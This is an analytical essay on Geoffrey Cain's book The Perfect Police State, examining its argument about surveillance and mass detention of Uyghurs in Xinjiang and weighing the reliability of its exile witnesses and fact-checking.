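# Geoffrey Cain's The Perfect Police State: argument, sources and reporting method

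## What does the book argue about Xinjiang?

Geoffrey Cain is an American investigative journalist who reported from Asia and the Middle East for twelve years and specialised in how authoritarian governments use technology. His first book, *Samsung Rising* (2020), is about the South Korean electronics company.

*The Perfect Police State* (Cain, 2021) describes how the Chinese government built a system of surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China that is home to Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Cain argues that the region became a testing ground for a police state that relied on data. He could do little reporting there himself, so he tells the story mainly through three Uyghur exiles: a student, a technology worker and a former spy.

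The Uyghurs number about eleven million. The historian Eric Schluessel explains in *A Review of “The Perfect Police State” by Geoffrey Cain* that they speak a language close to Turkish, that most of them practise Islam, and that they have a history of political independence. In July 2009 Uyghurs protested against cultural restrictions and economic inequality. The protests began peacefully, but ethnic riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed 197 people, according to Tom Miller's review of the book, *The US tech companies behind China’s mass surveillance* (2021). There were bombings and knife attacks in China in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 a hardline new party chief, Chen Quanguo, took over the region, and from 2017 the police sent people to internment camps without charge or trial. Cain puts the total at 1.8 million, including Kazakhs and other minorities, while Miller gives 1.5 million Uyghurs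 by the end of 2017. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational education centres and says they prevent extremism and terrorism.

People in Xinjiang call all this "the Situation". In WGLT's *'The Perfect Police State' Paints A Picture Of The Surveillance China Uses* (2021), a radio interview printed with the book's prologue, Cain says the euphemism lets them talk about their lives without revealing much to the authorities.

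### From internal enemy to testing laboratory

Cain's argument starts with politics. In WETA's *The Perfect Police State*, a televised bookshop talk, he says the state began to define the Uyghurs as an internal enemy in about 2013 or 2014. He offers several motives. Xinjiang has oil and minerals, and it is the land gateway for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, roads and other infrastructure abroad. Party leaders remembered how the Soviet Union broke up along national lines. Xi Jinping, president since 2013, also wanted a domestic enemy against whom he could consolidate power.

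Cain accepts that there was a real danger. He told Asia Times that some militants did want to turn Xinjiang into a caliphate and that some Uyghurs had gone to fight in Afghanistan and Syria. He objects to the response because it targeted everybody. He repeated to Sebastian Strangio of *The Diplomat* one official's explanation that nobody can pull up the weeds in a field of crops one at a time, so you have to spray the whole field.

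Schluessel, who teaches modern Chinese history, helps explain why the government turned to re-education. For years it had counted on economic development to calm the region, but development overwhelmingly favoured settlers from China's Han majority. Around 2016 Xi and other leaders accepted that the policy had not won people over. Schluessel would blame inequality and discrimination for that, but the leaders blamed Islamist extremism. They described it as a virus in people's minds, and used surveillance to find the people they considered infected and camps to treat them.

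Much of the equipment was already there. Cain dates Skynet, the nationwide programme of networked police cameras, to 2005. Irfan, his pseudonym for the technology worker, joined a telecom company in Urumqi in 2007 and installed cameras across the city. In *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery*, a piece adapted from the book, Cain writes that by 2010 and 2011 Irfan's team had the cameras and knew that algorithms could learn to recognise faces, but had almost no data to train them on. Irfan blamed state secrecy, which he said had left the government with poor records on its own people, even for its own use.

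Companies filled the gap. From April 2013 to August 2015, Irfan's office collected metadata from WeChat, China's main messaging app, showing who wrote to whom, when, and how long their calls lasted. Then it received orders to access the messages themselves. A national security law of July 2015 allowed the government to use such data for law enforcement. In the same years, Hikvision was making digital cameras, and the start-ups Megvii and SenseTime were improving face recognition. American companies helped. Intel and Nvidia supplied chips, Qualcomm invested, and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing contributed research. One executive told Cain that his firm had to survive as a business first and could build its moral values afterwards.

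Until about 2016, the cameras, checkpoints and message data were not connected in a single network. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) connected them. This police software pools data on residents and flags people for investigation. With it, Xinjiang moved to predictive policing, which uses data to pick out people for police attention before any crime is known.

*The Perfect Police State* describes Xinjiang as having become "a testing laboratory", a phrase quoted by Asia Times, and Cain expects the methods developed there to spread. He points to sales of Chinese surveillance systems in Central Asia and Africa, and his afterword discusses the United States, where hundreds of police departments have adopted face recognition and AI.

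### The police platform as Cain describes it

In *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his written testimony to a US congressional commission, Cain (2021) says the IJOP takes in camera footage, criminal and court histories, and information that police officers enter. In *How China perfected the police state*, a podcast interview with Isabelle Roughol, he adds purchases, phone apps, employment records and the routes people drive. Human Rights Watch (2019) had already reported that the platform received data on gas and electricity use and on parcel deliveries.

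People gather much of the information used in the surveillance system. In the prologue, a neighbourhood watch official responsible for ten homes comes round every day to look for "irregularities" such as religious books or a fourth child. When she leaves, she scans a card at the door to record the visit.

Former technology workers told Cain that the data trained a "crude, simple algorithm", which looked for correlations and used them to pick out residents as likely criminals. The system then sends a "bump" or "nudge" to the smartphone of a local police officer, who is supposed to investigate or detain the person. Often the officer cannot tell what prompted the alert.

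The triggers Cain lists are trivial, such as suddenly taking up exercise, coming home by the back door, or being late for work because of flu. In the prologue, which follows an imagined resident through a single day, a man may get into trouble because a camera has caught him praying in a mosque or buying a six-pack of beer. Later that morning, office workers watch a propaganda film that lists suddenly giving up drinking as a sign of a terrorist, so both buying alcohol and giving it up can count against a man. If the scanner at a shop entrance then shows the word "untrustworthy", the guards turn him away, police question him, and he may end up in a camp.

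It is less clear how much of this comes from people who had seen the IJOP at work. Irfan had lost access to the sensitive systems by the autumn of 2015, and Cain's own chronology dates the platform later. Irfan's first-hand account describes a forerunner that searched WeChat messages for words like "Koran" and "terrorist" and returned scraps of information about people: a young woman liked going to the cinema, a young father perhaps drank too much, and others were possible terrorists. His team did not understand how the software had reached these results, and he did not know whether the suspects were really suspicious. Cain also cites other technology workers, but does not identify them in his testimony.

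Cain's interviews should also be read with care. He told Roughol that buying nappies can raise a Xinjiang resident's standing with the government and that playing too many video games will lower it. In his chapter on the technology, the same examples come from an executive of Sesame Credit, a commercial credit-scoring service, who was describing its customers to a Chinese magazine. Cain adds in that chapter that China's social credit system was far from centralised, because rival offices within the companies would not share their data. In the interview, he seems to have applied an example about Sesame Credit's customers to government ratings of Xinjiang residents.

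### "Perfect because of its imperfections"

The "perfect" police state of Cain's title is a flawed system. In a bookshop talk, he called it "perfect because of its imperfections". Technology workers had told him that it was not very sophisticated. They said that the algorithms were crude, some of the data were bad, and there was too much data for anyone to sort the useful from the useless.

When software flags people for no discernible reason, residents can't learn what to avoid, because any habit might be the wrong one. Their safest course is to be as conspicuously loyal as possible in everything, as the state wanted. If the software reliably picked out people who were planning attacks, residents would eventually discover what triggered it, avoid doing that, and stay out of the camps.

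Cain gave Roughol a hypothetical example. Cameras count thirty backpacks in the region one day and fifty the next. The software flags the rise as a sign of a coming bomb attack, so the police stop everyone with a backpack, search the bags and send the owners to a camp for a week of loyalty classes. This method is useless for predicting attacks but effective at frightening people, who cannot know in advance when carrying a backpack will get them detained. In Cain's view, the mistakes don't trouble the authorities, because even an innocent person can come out of the camp more loyal.

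Cain explains the psychology of surveillance through the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells stand in a ring around a central guard post. The guard can see into every cell, but the inmates cannot see the guard, so they behave as if he were always watching, even when the post is empty. One of the few Uyghurs who would talk to Cain inside Xinjiang in 2017 used the comparison to explain the region to him.

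The panopticon comparison fits Xinjiang only loosely. Miller observes that in Xinjiang, unlike in Bentham's prison, the technology monitors nearly everybody most of the time. A second difference matters more for Cain's claim. Like inmates of the panopticon, the people Cain interviewed were unsure whether anyone was watching, but they were also unsure of the rules, which an inmate can know.

People in Xinjiang reacted by policing themselves and one another. Refugees told Cain that they dreaded any departure from their daily schedule and had trained themselves to answer police questions like robots. In *Big Tech S3E18* (2021), a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Cain explains that someone who thought a friend might be about to inform on him would decide to inform first, hoping that his ranking would rise and the computers would leave him alone.

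The system's flaws also hurt the state, as the case of Cain's main witness shows. The student, whom he calls Maysem, got out of detention after about a week. Cain says she and her family managed this by exploiting gaps in the bureaucracy.

### Did anyone design this?

Schluessel reads the book as showing that no single architect designed the system, even though its arbitrary arrests work so well as terror. In his reading, ethnic and religious oppression and digital surveillance grew together haphazardly, in the hands of officials obsessed with security and executives who wanted government contracts.

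Schluessel finds a feedback loop in Cain's account. Ambitious officials issued vague directives and set strict quotas for the number of potential terrorists that neighbourhood monitors had to identify. The monitors met the quotas, and their reports became training data for the IJOP, which then flagged more people of the same sort as enemies. Officials who already half believed their own propaganda could take this as confirmation. Schluessel calls the result an "illusion of control" and thinks it was predictable, because predictive policing in the United States has reproduced the prejudices in police data.

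Cain has suggested both that the terror came out of bad data and quotas and that somebody designed it. In the podcast episode he says the system is "designed to keep people on their toes". In *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* (Cain, 2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that the top party leadership held centralised control over many of the surveillance systems. These accounts can be partly reconciled, because leaders may well control a system today that nobody planned as a whole, but they still differ on whether the terror was designed. Schluessel credits Cain with refusing, in the book, to assign precise motives to leaders without documentary evidence, and that more cautious position is easier to defend.

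### Can a failed predictor be a successful test?

Cain himself says the IJOP predicts crime "with great inaccuracy", so calling Xinjiang a laboratory whose results other governments will want may seem strange.

Cain holds that the experiment's aim was the "total assimilation" of millions of people, a phrase Kirkus Reviews quotes from the book. By that measure, he thinks it has gone frighteningly well. It failed at forecasting crime, but a dragnet can serve the aim of assimilation without forecasting anything.

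This supports the word "laboratory" but weakens the warning that the system could spread to other countries. Cain told Roughol that the authorities could send a metal elephant round the streets, announce that it was watching people, and frighten them just as much, because everyone has seen what this government is capable of. If so, most of the fear comes from the camps, the checkpoints and the officials who lodge in people's homes, and little of it from the AI. Another government can buy the cameras from a Chinese supplier, but not the rest. The exports Cain describes are more ordinary: 883 cameras for the capital of Uzbekistan, and help that Huawei technicians allegedly gave Uganda's government in getting into the phones of opposition bloggers, which Huawei denies. These are reasons to worry, but they amount to spying on opponents, which is less severe than detaining a people.

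It is hard to tell whether Cain expects the project to succeed even in Xinjiang. A 2022 review in Middle East Quarterly, also titled *The Perfect Police State*, recalls that the Spanish in Mindanao, the Dutch in Aceh and the French in Algeria all tried to control Muslim subjects and failed. The review says Cain believes the Chinese Communist Party can do better, "as Cain's title suggests".

Cain said nearly the opposite at the bookshop. He argued that personality cults tend to consume themselves, and he did not think the politics behind Xinjiang were sustainable. He took the leaks of internal party documents as a sign of deep discontent somewhere in the system. But he added that an AI system that watches everyone might keep such a regime going, and he called all of this conjecture. He told Asia Times that Xinjiang was like Stalin's Great Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution, in that a system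 where everyone is a target may end up destroying the people who built it. The reviewer has probably taken an ironic title at face value, though Cain encourages that reading when he writes of a surveillance state "so well-honed and menacing".

### Is it genocide?

Miller complains more bluntly that Cain avoids several thorny questions, including whether Beijing is committing genocide. The book does contain the relevant facts, since the prologue already mentions compulsory birth control pills and forced sterilisation.

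In interviews soon after publication, Cain said China had committed genocide under international law. He told Strangio in August 2021 that the state was sterilising women by force, which met the legal definition. He described the campaign as the "slow, sinister erasure" of a culture, unlike twentieth-century genocides with death camps and gas chambers. He also told Roughol that the legal criteria were met. In testimony to the congressional commission that November, he referred more cautiously to "the beginnings of genocide". At the Senate hearing of June 2023, he said without that qualification that China had used AI to carry out genocide.

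The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists measures to prevent births within a group. It does not cover the destruction of a culture by itself, which is why some experts, as Miller notes, prefer the term "cultural genocide". Legally, Cain's answer therefore depends on the sterilisations, and the Convention also requires an intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part. The government says that it wants lower birth rates for the sake of prosperity. In the bookshop talk, Cain replied that nobody really believes this any more, and that the purpose is in all probability to shrink the Uyghur population until it no longer matters. Here he infers the policymakers' intent from the policy's effects, a kind of inference that Schluessel praises him for avoiding in the book. His claim also fits awkwardly with the account of officials who blundered into mass detention, although a government could build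 the IJOP without a clear plan and still have a clear purpose for the sterilisations.

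## Whose stories carry the book?

Cain interviewed 168 people, but he builds the book around three Uyghurs who ended up in Turkey. He invented the names of the student, Maysem, and the technology worker, Irfan, to protect them and their relatives. Yusupjan Ahmet, who spied for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, appears under his own name because he had already gone public.

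### Maysem

Cain calls Maysem his key protagonist, and the publisher, PublicAffairs, advertises the book as the story of "one young woman's attempt to escape". Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur activist who worked with Cain, told him about her.

She came from a well-to-do Kashgar family that the party trusted. In the bookshop talk that WETA broadcast, Cain described a girl who read everything from Persian epics to Jane Austen, finished school near the top of the region and won a place at an elite university in Beijing. She was a devout communist and seemed likely to become a diplomat. In Beijing, people laughed at her veil and told her she was a foreigner. According to Schluessel, she also studied under Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur scholar who is now in prison. After graduating, she moved to Ankara for a master's degree.

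Each summer she went home and found more police posts, closer monitoring of WeChat and less trust between neighbours. Cain thinks the months away made the change easier for her to see than for people who lived through it day by day.

In the summer of 2016 an official came to the door and told Maysem that she was suspicious because she was studying in Turkey and read so many books, and because neighbours had talked about her vivid imagination. The family had to install a camera in the living room, connected to the police station. According to the Asia Times review, the authorities also ordered a source, evidently Maysem, to repaint the inside of her home from pale blue, a colour associated with Uyghur independence, to communist red. Every weekend she had to report to the police station, where three officers asked what she had done that morning, whether she read the Koran, and why she had come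 in through the back door the day before.

In September the local government office summoned her, and a car took her to one of the first known re-education centres in Kashgar. Cain told WGLT that she expected to attend lessons for six hours a day and sleep at home. Within hours the authorities moved her to a bigger and harsher "detention centre", where she shared a cell the size of a living room with other women and had to urinate in a bucket. They made her chant slogans in praise of the party and write tributes to Xi Jinping. Miller quotes one tribute: "You are the sun, you are the moon, you are the mountains!" Schluessel also mentions beatings, and interrogators who pressed her to deny the evidence of her own senses. The Asia Times review describes an internee, who again seems to be Maysem, spending eight hours in the sun shackled to an iron seat called a tiger chair.

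The other women shocked Maysem more than the conditions did. They did not smile, frown or cry, and she compared them to people who had lost their memories in a car crash. Cain relies on this image when he argues that the camps erase a person's identity. But Maysem was there for only about a week and could hardly have known whether the women had lost their feelings or were hiding them from the guards. Cain saw equally blank faces on the streets of Kashgar in December 2017, and he told WGLT that people there kept their heads down so nobody would stop them. Maysem's account of herself is firmer evidence. She needed time in Turkey to recover from the daily exercises in denying reality, even after such a short stay.

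Her mother helped her get out, and a kind of underground railroad that still existed in 2016 helped her leave. She got a bus ticket, returned to Turkey and married her boyfriend. Soon afterwards, the government began seizing passports. She believes the authorities took her entire family to a camp in late 2017 or early 2018.

### Irfan

Irfan describes how the authorities and their contractors built the surveillance system in the years before the camps. He grew up in Urumqi, where many of the best jobs went to Han migrants, and he had trouble finding work until a friend with access to the mayor made a call on his behalf. The telecom company that hired him in 2007 worked under contract to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. He became a mid-senior manager with access to both the company's network and the local public security office.

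His teams used municipal data to place cameras in alleys and on corners known for purse-snatching, or on streets where drivers tended to speed. They ran optical cables from the cameras to a police control room. In the excerpt that Cain published separately, Irfan says his supervisors told him the government wanted to fight crime, and that he considered this an honourable mission. The cameras had been up for years by the time the software was searching private messages. Much of the early work would have looked ordinary in any large city, which helps explain how decent people came to build the system.

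Irfan lost his post at about that point. He was one of the few Uyghurs in the office, and he thought his Han colleagues feared he would leak information to other Uyghurs. They stopped greeting him and made him wait outside the sensitive rooms. He ended up at a television station, broadcasting films about how happily Uyghurs lived. He fled to Turkey in 2018.

Cain describes Irfan's knowledge more broadly in his written testimony to Congress than in the excerpt. According to the testimony, Irfan witnessed the rollout of AI, face recognition and voice recognition between 2010 and 2015. In the excerpt, the software he watched at the end could only analyse WeChat messages. The excerpt is the safer guide to what he saw, because it quotes him and ties his words to particular jobs.

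### Yusupjan Ahmet

Ahmet comes from Karamay, in northern Xinjiang. He told Cain that in the early 2010s he meant to go to Afghanistan and become a jihadist fighter, but that the authorities imprisoned him. They tortured and threatened his mother until he agreed to spy on other Uyghurs, and he began with his extended family.

In 2017 a former military officer in Pakistan helped get Ahmet into Afghanistan. There he posed as a jihadist, joined a Taliban militia and reported on Chinese citizens, mainly Uyghurs, who had gone there to fight. Later that year the ministry moved him to Istanbul and told him to look for work in Uyghur-owned businesses. Its officers said the Turkestan Islamic Party, a militant group, had built widespread underground networks among the exiles, but Ahmet found no evidence of them. He defected in 2018 and hid in Zonguldak, a small industrial town on the Black Sea, where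 he worked at a petrol station.

He has told much the same story to others. Radio Free Asia (2020) interviewed him in hospital after a gunman shot him in Istanbul. South China Morning Post's *Uygur man who claims he was forced to be an informer* reports that he had spoken to Al Jazeera in February 2019. It also gives three versions of his name. In these accounts, too, he says he began spying in 2012 because the state was holding his mother. He told Al Jazeera that his captors recruited him during eighteen months in a detention centre, where he worked as a janitor and saw interrogators torture people.

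The accounts differ in some small details. According to Radio Free Asia, the authorities arrested Ahmet as he tried to fly to the Middle East, and he moved to Zonguldak after talking to the media. In Cain's version he was heading for Afghanistan, and the move seems to come earlier. The agreement on the main points shows that Ahmet has been consistent, but it does not corroborate his story, because he is the source every time.

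Cain uses Ahmet to show how officials came to believe their own propaganda. He told Strangio (2021), in *Geoffrey Cain on Xinjiang's Perfect Police State*, that the state watched everybody because it believed its own claim that Xinjiang was "teeming with terrorists". Schluessel draws the same lesson from the spy's story.

In his testimony to Congress, however, Cain says Ahmet concluded that the claims were little more than a conspiracy theory "designed to justify" the mass detention of Uyghurs. If officials designed the theory as an excuse, they may never have believed it. Ahmet's mission suggests that at least some did, since an intelligence service has little reason to send an agent after a network it knows to be imaginary. But Ahmet told Al Jazeera that he reported what exiles ate and drank and what they did at home, which officials might want to know about any community they hoped to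 control, whether or not they thought it was hiding terrorists.

His failure to find the networks is also limited evidence that they did not exist. One man looking for work in Istanbul could easily miss a small secret cell, though he would probably have noticed networks as widespread as his handlers described. The danger was at least partly real, because Ahmet had once set out to join the jihad himself.

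### Who saw the finished system?

Cain's three main witnesses knew the surveillance system at different times, which are easier to compare in order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Irfan joins the telecom company in Urumqi |
| 2012 | Ahmet begins to spy for the state |
| Autumn 2015 | Irfan loses access to the surveillance work |
| September 2016 | The authorities detain Maysem in Kashgar |
| December 2016 | The first version of the IJOP police app comes out |
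| 2017 | Mass detentions begin; Ahmet goes to Afghanistan and then Turkey |
| 2018 | Irfan leaves Xinjiang; Ahmet defects |

The app's date comes from its source code, which Human Rights Watch examined. The platform behind the app may be somewhat older, but by then Irfan had lost access for more than a year, and Maysem's week in detention was probably over. Ahmet spent 2017 abroad, working for an intelligence service rather than for the police who used the IJOP. So none of the three could describe the mature system from the inside. Irfan lived in Xinjiang until 2018 and could describe the first year of mass detentions as a resident, but he no longer knew what went on in the control room.

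In his testimony, Cain credits the inside account to "former Uyghur technology workers, from major Chinese companies". At the bookshop he spoke of people who had worked on the surveillance system in Xinjiang, and he told Roughol that he had interviewed people who had "actually worked on this tech". He does not say in any of these places how many there were, which companies employed them or when they left. He also mentions leaked documents without describing them. An employee of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, appears in the excerpt but discusses rivalry between the company's divisions, not the police platform.

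It is therefore impossible to establish who supplied the inside account of the IJOP, or whether any of Cain's sources worked on it after 2016. Irfan's own story gives some reason to doubt that any did. His employer moved him out just as the work became sensitive, apparently because he was a Uyghur. If other companies did the same, few Uyghur engineers can have worked on the finished platform. That is a guess based on one office, and there may have been exceptions. Anyone who did work on the IJOP would also have had good reasons to stay anonymous.

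Cain claims that the system frightens people because it works badly. Part of his evidence is Irfan's complaint that nobody understood the software's conclusions, but Irfan was talking about the WeChat program of 2015. For the same complaint about the later system, readers have to trust workers they know almost nothing about.

Maysem's interrogations suggest one way the two periods might be connected. In 2016, three police officers asked her why she had used the back door. Cain later lists the choice of door among the things that could make the IJOP flag a resident. The police may have been asking such questions before they had the platform, and the software may have incorporated their grounds for suspicion along with their data.

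Cain had many more witnesses to the harm the detentions caused. In a passage quoted in the Middle East Quarterly review, he writes that every Uyghur he interviewed from 2017 to 2020 had at least two relatives and three friends who had disappeared. About a third said their entire families were gone. The imagined day in the prologue is also set after 2017 and does not retell any one narrator's experience.

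### How the stories fit together

The book does not follow the order of the table. In his Asia Times review, Andrew Salmon writes that the chapters leap between politics, technology and the misfortunes of the main characters "with no strict timeline in place", and that he "frequently found himself confused". He still calls the book a compelling read.

Schluessel is more comfortable with the structure. He sees two narratives that gradually intertwine, one about China's drive for technological dominance and the other about its fumbling attempt to define and defeat an internal enemy. No single witness could have told both. Irfan watched software pick out suspects, Maysem had to answer the police without knowing what had prompted their questions, and Ahmet heard from intelligence officers what they claimed to fear. Moving between the three lets Cain put the engineers, the officials and a detainee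 into the same story. Miller complains that Cain relies heavily on other people's reporting, but he thinks the book's real value is in tying the threads together.

The same method can mislead. Irfan worked in Urumqi, about a thousand kilometres from Kashgar, and had lost his access roughly a year before Maysem was detained. But a reader who has just read about his office searching messages for terrorists will naturally suppose that something similar picked her out.

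Published accounts of Cain's work differ on why the authorities took her. The Asia Times interview puts it down to "a glitch in the AI system", while Schluessel writes only of bureaucratic bungling. The official who came to her door gave reasons that didn't require AI: she studied in Turkey, she read a great deal, and the neighbours had been talking. A program may also have flagged her earlier, but nothing she is reported to have seen or heard shows that it did.

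## How did Cain report and check the story?

Cain had little chance to settle such questions in Kashgar itself. He told the congressional commission that he last visited Xinjiang in December 2017, and that the authorities detained him within three days and asked him to leave. He has stayed away since, to protect his data, his sources and himself.

### What "undercover" meant

The book's subtitle begins *An Undercover Odyssey*, and Cain's cover was to travel as a tourist. He told Roughol that he was a journalist on a tourist visa, which he called "terribly illegal" in China, and that he felt lucky the authorities had not pursued a case against him. According to the Asia Times review, he had a beard, a backpack, a phone with nothing incriminating on it, and a watch with a voice recorder inside. Cain does not describe taking on any other false identity or getting into a camp.

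Cain had been to the region many times, so he could see how much heavier the policing had become, but he could hardly interview anyone. He told Roughol that you can't walk up to people in the street there and ask what is happening. In the WETA broadcast, he explained that the Uyghur who compared the region to a panopticon was a well-informed assistant of his. PublicAffairs advertises "his own reporting from Xinjiang" alongside the testimony of exiles, but Cain more modestly told WGLT that he had reported "mainly through refugees".

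Correspondents with press cards had similar trouble. When the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China surveyed its members in December 2018, 24 of them described specific interference on trips to Xinjiang. The authorities had openly followed 23 of the 24, told or forced 19 to delete data, and detained 14 of them or their colleagues. Nathan VanderKlippe of the *Globe and Mail* counted at least nine cars and twenty people following him over nearly 1,600 kilometres. Axel Dorloff, a German radio reporter, often avoided interviewing people because he might put them in danger.

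Isobel Yeung of Vice News used Cain's method in 2019 and got somewhat further. She explained in Radio Free Asia's *Foreign Journalists Endure Formidable Obstacles, Risks to Report on China's Policies* that she and a colleague went in as travel bloggers. Security officers briefly detained them and told them to delete footage, but they came back with pictures of armed patrols and of police teaching shopkeepers to use clubs. Between her two trips, exiles in Istanbul told her that the state was keeping detainees' children in buildings that looked like schools. Their accounts led her to look for these places in Hotan, in the south of the region, and she saw children at one of them on a Sunday.

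### Three years among exiles

Cain began researching Xinjiang in 2016 and 2017, when Uyghur friends in Thailand, South Korea and elsewhere told him that their relatives were disappearing. He says he conducted his interviews in China, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan between August 2017 and February 2021. After his last visit to Kashgar, he moved for about three years to Turkey, where roughly 50,000 Uyghur refugees live, according to the South China Morning Post. The Fund for Investigative Journalism gave him a grant.

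Working in Turkey gave Cain access to people who could speak, but they were not typical of Xinjiang. According to Asia Times, having relatives overseas could mark a resident as a future criminal, and an official had told Maysem that studying in Turkey made her look suspicious. The families of Uyghurs in Turkey were therefore probably more likely than others to end up in camps. A third of Cain's Uyghur interviewees had lost their entire families, which is strong evidence of what happened to exiles' relatives, but that proportion can't be applied to the whole region.

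Descriptions of Cain's 168 interviews vary. In his testimony, Cain says he interviewed "168 Uyghur and Kazakh refugees", but he then includes among them American and European diplomats, Chinese government officials and academics, as well as former detainees, their relatives, technology workers and former intelligence operatives. Some of these people, such as Uyghur academics, may well be refugees, but American diplomats are not. Kirkus Reviews describes all 168 as Uyghurs and refers to hundreds of hours of interviews, while Strangio mentions only "dozens of interviews with Uyghur exiles".

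The 168 people were probably all of Cain's interviewees, and the word "refugees" is probably a drafting mistake. The same document dates the book to June 2020, a year too early. The list may also be incomplete, because it omits the executives at Huawei and other companies whom Schluessel says Cain interviewed.

Cain does not say in the testimony how many of the 168 people had been in a camp. A hundred former detainees with matching stories would be much better evidence about the camps than ten detainees and ninety relatives, officials and professors. The mixed group would be more useful for explaining how the system came about.

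### The man who made the introductions

Schluessel reports that Abduweli Ayup introduced Cain to most of the interviewees. Cain called him an assistant and a partner at the bookshop, and said the two had "collaborated deeply" on the book. Ayup is a scholar and activist who has recorded many eyewitness accounts himself. He is also a former detainee, and Al Jazeera reports his allegation that he was raped and tortured during fifteen months in detention in China.

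Cain could hardly have managed without someone like him, because few Uyghur exiles in Turkey would tell an unknown American about their families unless somebody they trusted had vouched for him. They were afraid of informers, with reason. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, surveyed 93 Uyghurs there in 2022 and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had set up networks to spy on them.

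The accounts are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Each person may be describing what really happened to them, but an activist mostly knows people who are willing to talk and will think first of the most striking cases, so the group may be unusual. The activist told Cain about Maysem because she was one of the first people to escape the camps. People in the same circle may also come to describe their experiences in the same words after hearing one another's stories for years. Fifty witnesses who all came through one man are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than fifty who came through different people, though none of this is a reason to think that anyone lied.

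Ayup helped other journalists too. The news agency ANI reports that Ayup had known Ahmet for many years, urged him to go public, and introduced him to Al Jazeera reporters in 2018. Al Jazeera's and Cain's accounts of Ahmet therefore share an intermediary as well as a witness. A better test would compare Ayup's contacts with witnesses whom someone else found. Schluessel mentions one possible source, the Kazakh activist Serikzhan Bilash, who has also recorded many accounts.

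### Whose names Cain changed

Cain did not anonymize people whose stories were already public, such as Ahmet. At Maysem's request, he obscured some details of her story as well as changing her name. Irfan was revealing what China would probably treat as state secrets. He feared that his relatives would be imprisoned, and that he would be imprisoned or even executed if he ever had to return. Cain and his publisher also consulted experts on cybersecurity and physical security.

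These precautions were necessary, but they make the book harder to check. Cain says he removed "lots of details" about Maysem. If her story seemed to conflict with a public record, a reader could not tell whether she was mistaken or Cain was protecting her.

The name of Irfan's employer would help most in verifying his account. In his testimony, Cain instead points out that the US Department of Commerce has sanctioned every company Irfan described, over similar accusations. But he also asks Congress to make the department publish its evidence regularly, because it sometimes gives little detail about why it sanctioned a company. If the reasons are vague, nobody can tell whether they match what Irfan saw.

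### Three months of fact-checking

Before publication, Cain spent three months working with a professional fact-checker and a journalist to find inconsistencies, omissions and inaccuracies in his research. They compared his interviews with what other refugees, academics and journalists had published, including investigations in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and BuzzFeed. They looked up camps and other sites on Google Maps satellite images, read technology companies' press releases and official reports, and double-checked Chinese-language media.

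The strength of this evidence depends on the claim. A satellite image can confirm that a walled compound stood where a witness said it did, but not that the witness was inside it. A press release is good evidence that a company offered a product but poor evidence that it worked, since companies exaggerate what they sell. This matters because Cain argues that the technology was much cruder than it appeared.

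Comparing refugees' accounts can expose one that differs sharply from the rest. But by 2021 newspapers had been describing the camps for several years, so someone who had never been in one could have learned what to say. A detail is stronger evidence if the witness gave it before anyone had published it.

### The shooting of Yusupjan Ahmet

Ahmet's shooting is a useful test of this kind of checking, because several journalists covered it and he survived to describe it. He was shot in Istanbul on the evening of Monday 2 November 2020. AFP's *Uighur man in Turkish hospital after shooting* (2020) relied on a Turkish news agency. A reporter interviewed him in hospital the next day for Radio Free Asia's *Self-Proclaimed Uyghur Former Chinese Spy Shot by Unknown Assailant in Turkey*. An informant sent a link to a local report to Steve Chao, who had interviewed Ahmet for Al Jazeera, and Chao later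 described the attack in Spyscape's podcast episode *The Destroyed Man*. Cain gives his version in his testimony.

| Account | Where it happened | Who attacked him | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | Outside, where he had gone for cigarettes | A gunman, who escaped | Shoulder and arm; serious condition |
| Radio Free Asia | The entrance to a friend's building | A man who had said he was Azeri | Shoulder and back; stable condition |
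| Spyscape | The stairwell of the friend's building | Two men, one of whom fired | Paralysis |
| Cain | The street outside the friend's flat | A man, reportedly Azeri | Back of the shoulder; unable to walk for months |

All four agree that somebody shot him in Istanbul and that he lived. ANI got even that wrong and reported his death.

Most of the differences look like details lost in retelling. Ahmet told Radio Free Asia that he had noticed a man loitering near his friend's building and gone over to speak to him. About ninety minutes later the man rang the bell, came up to the third floor and went down again. Ahmet followed, pushed open the street door and saw him holding a gun. The first bullet spun Ahmet round before the man fired again, which would explain how an attacker in front of him could hit him in the back.

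Cain told the bookshop audience that the gunman "just walked up behind him", which sounds like a professional killing. Ahmet described a clumsier gunman, who hung about for hours, chatted to Ahmet and let him come so close that he thought one more step would have been enough to catch the man.

The names are easier to reconcile. AFP calls him Yusufujrang Aimaitijiang, also known as Yusupjan Emet and Yusuf Amat, while Radio Free Asia calls him Yusufjan Amet. These look like versions of one name, the longest apparently transliterated through Chinese. The South China Morning Post says he used a false name with Al Jazeera, but "Yusuf Amat" does little to conceal his identity, and Chao did not hide the man's face.

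Accounts of Ahmet's earlier movements are harder to reconcile. Cain says the Ministry of State Security sent him to Istanbul in 2017 to look for militants among the exiles. Chao says Ahmet's handler ordered him from Afghanistan to Pakistan, and that he then got fed up, cut off contact and ended up in Turkey. If Chao is right, Ahmet's failure to find militants in Istanbul is not evidence of what the ministry believed, because it had not sent him there to look. But the South China Morning Post, summarising Al Jazeera's report of February 2019, lists Turkey among the countries where Ahmet said he had spied. Chao probably shortened the story for the podcast.

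According to the same Radio Free Asia summary, Ahmet spied abroad from 2012 to 2018, but Cain writes that he was sent abroad only in 2017, after years of informing on people at home. Chao supports Cain, saying that the handler first sent Ahmet back to his hometown to report on relatives and friends. Chao also helps to date the move to Zonguldak, because he says Ahmet was already in hiding when they met and turned up in workman's overalls. Cain's order of events is therefore the more likely one.

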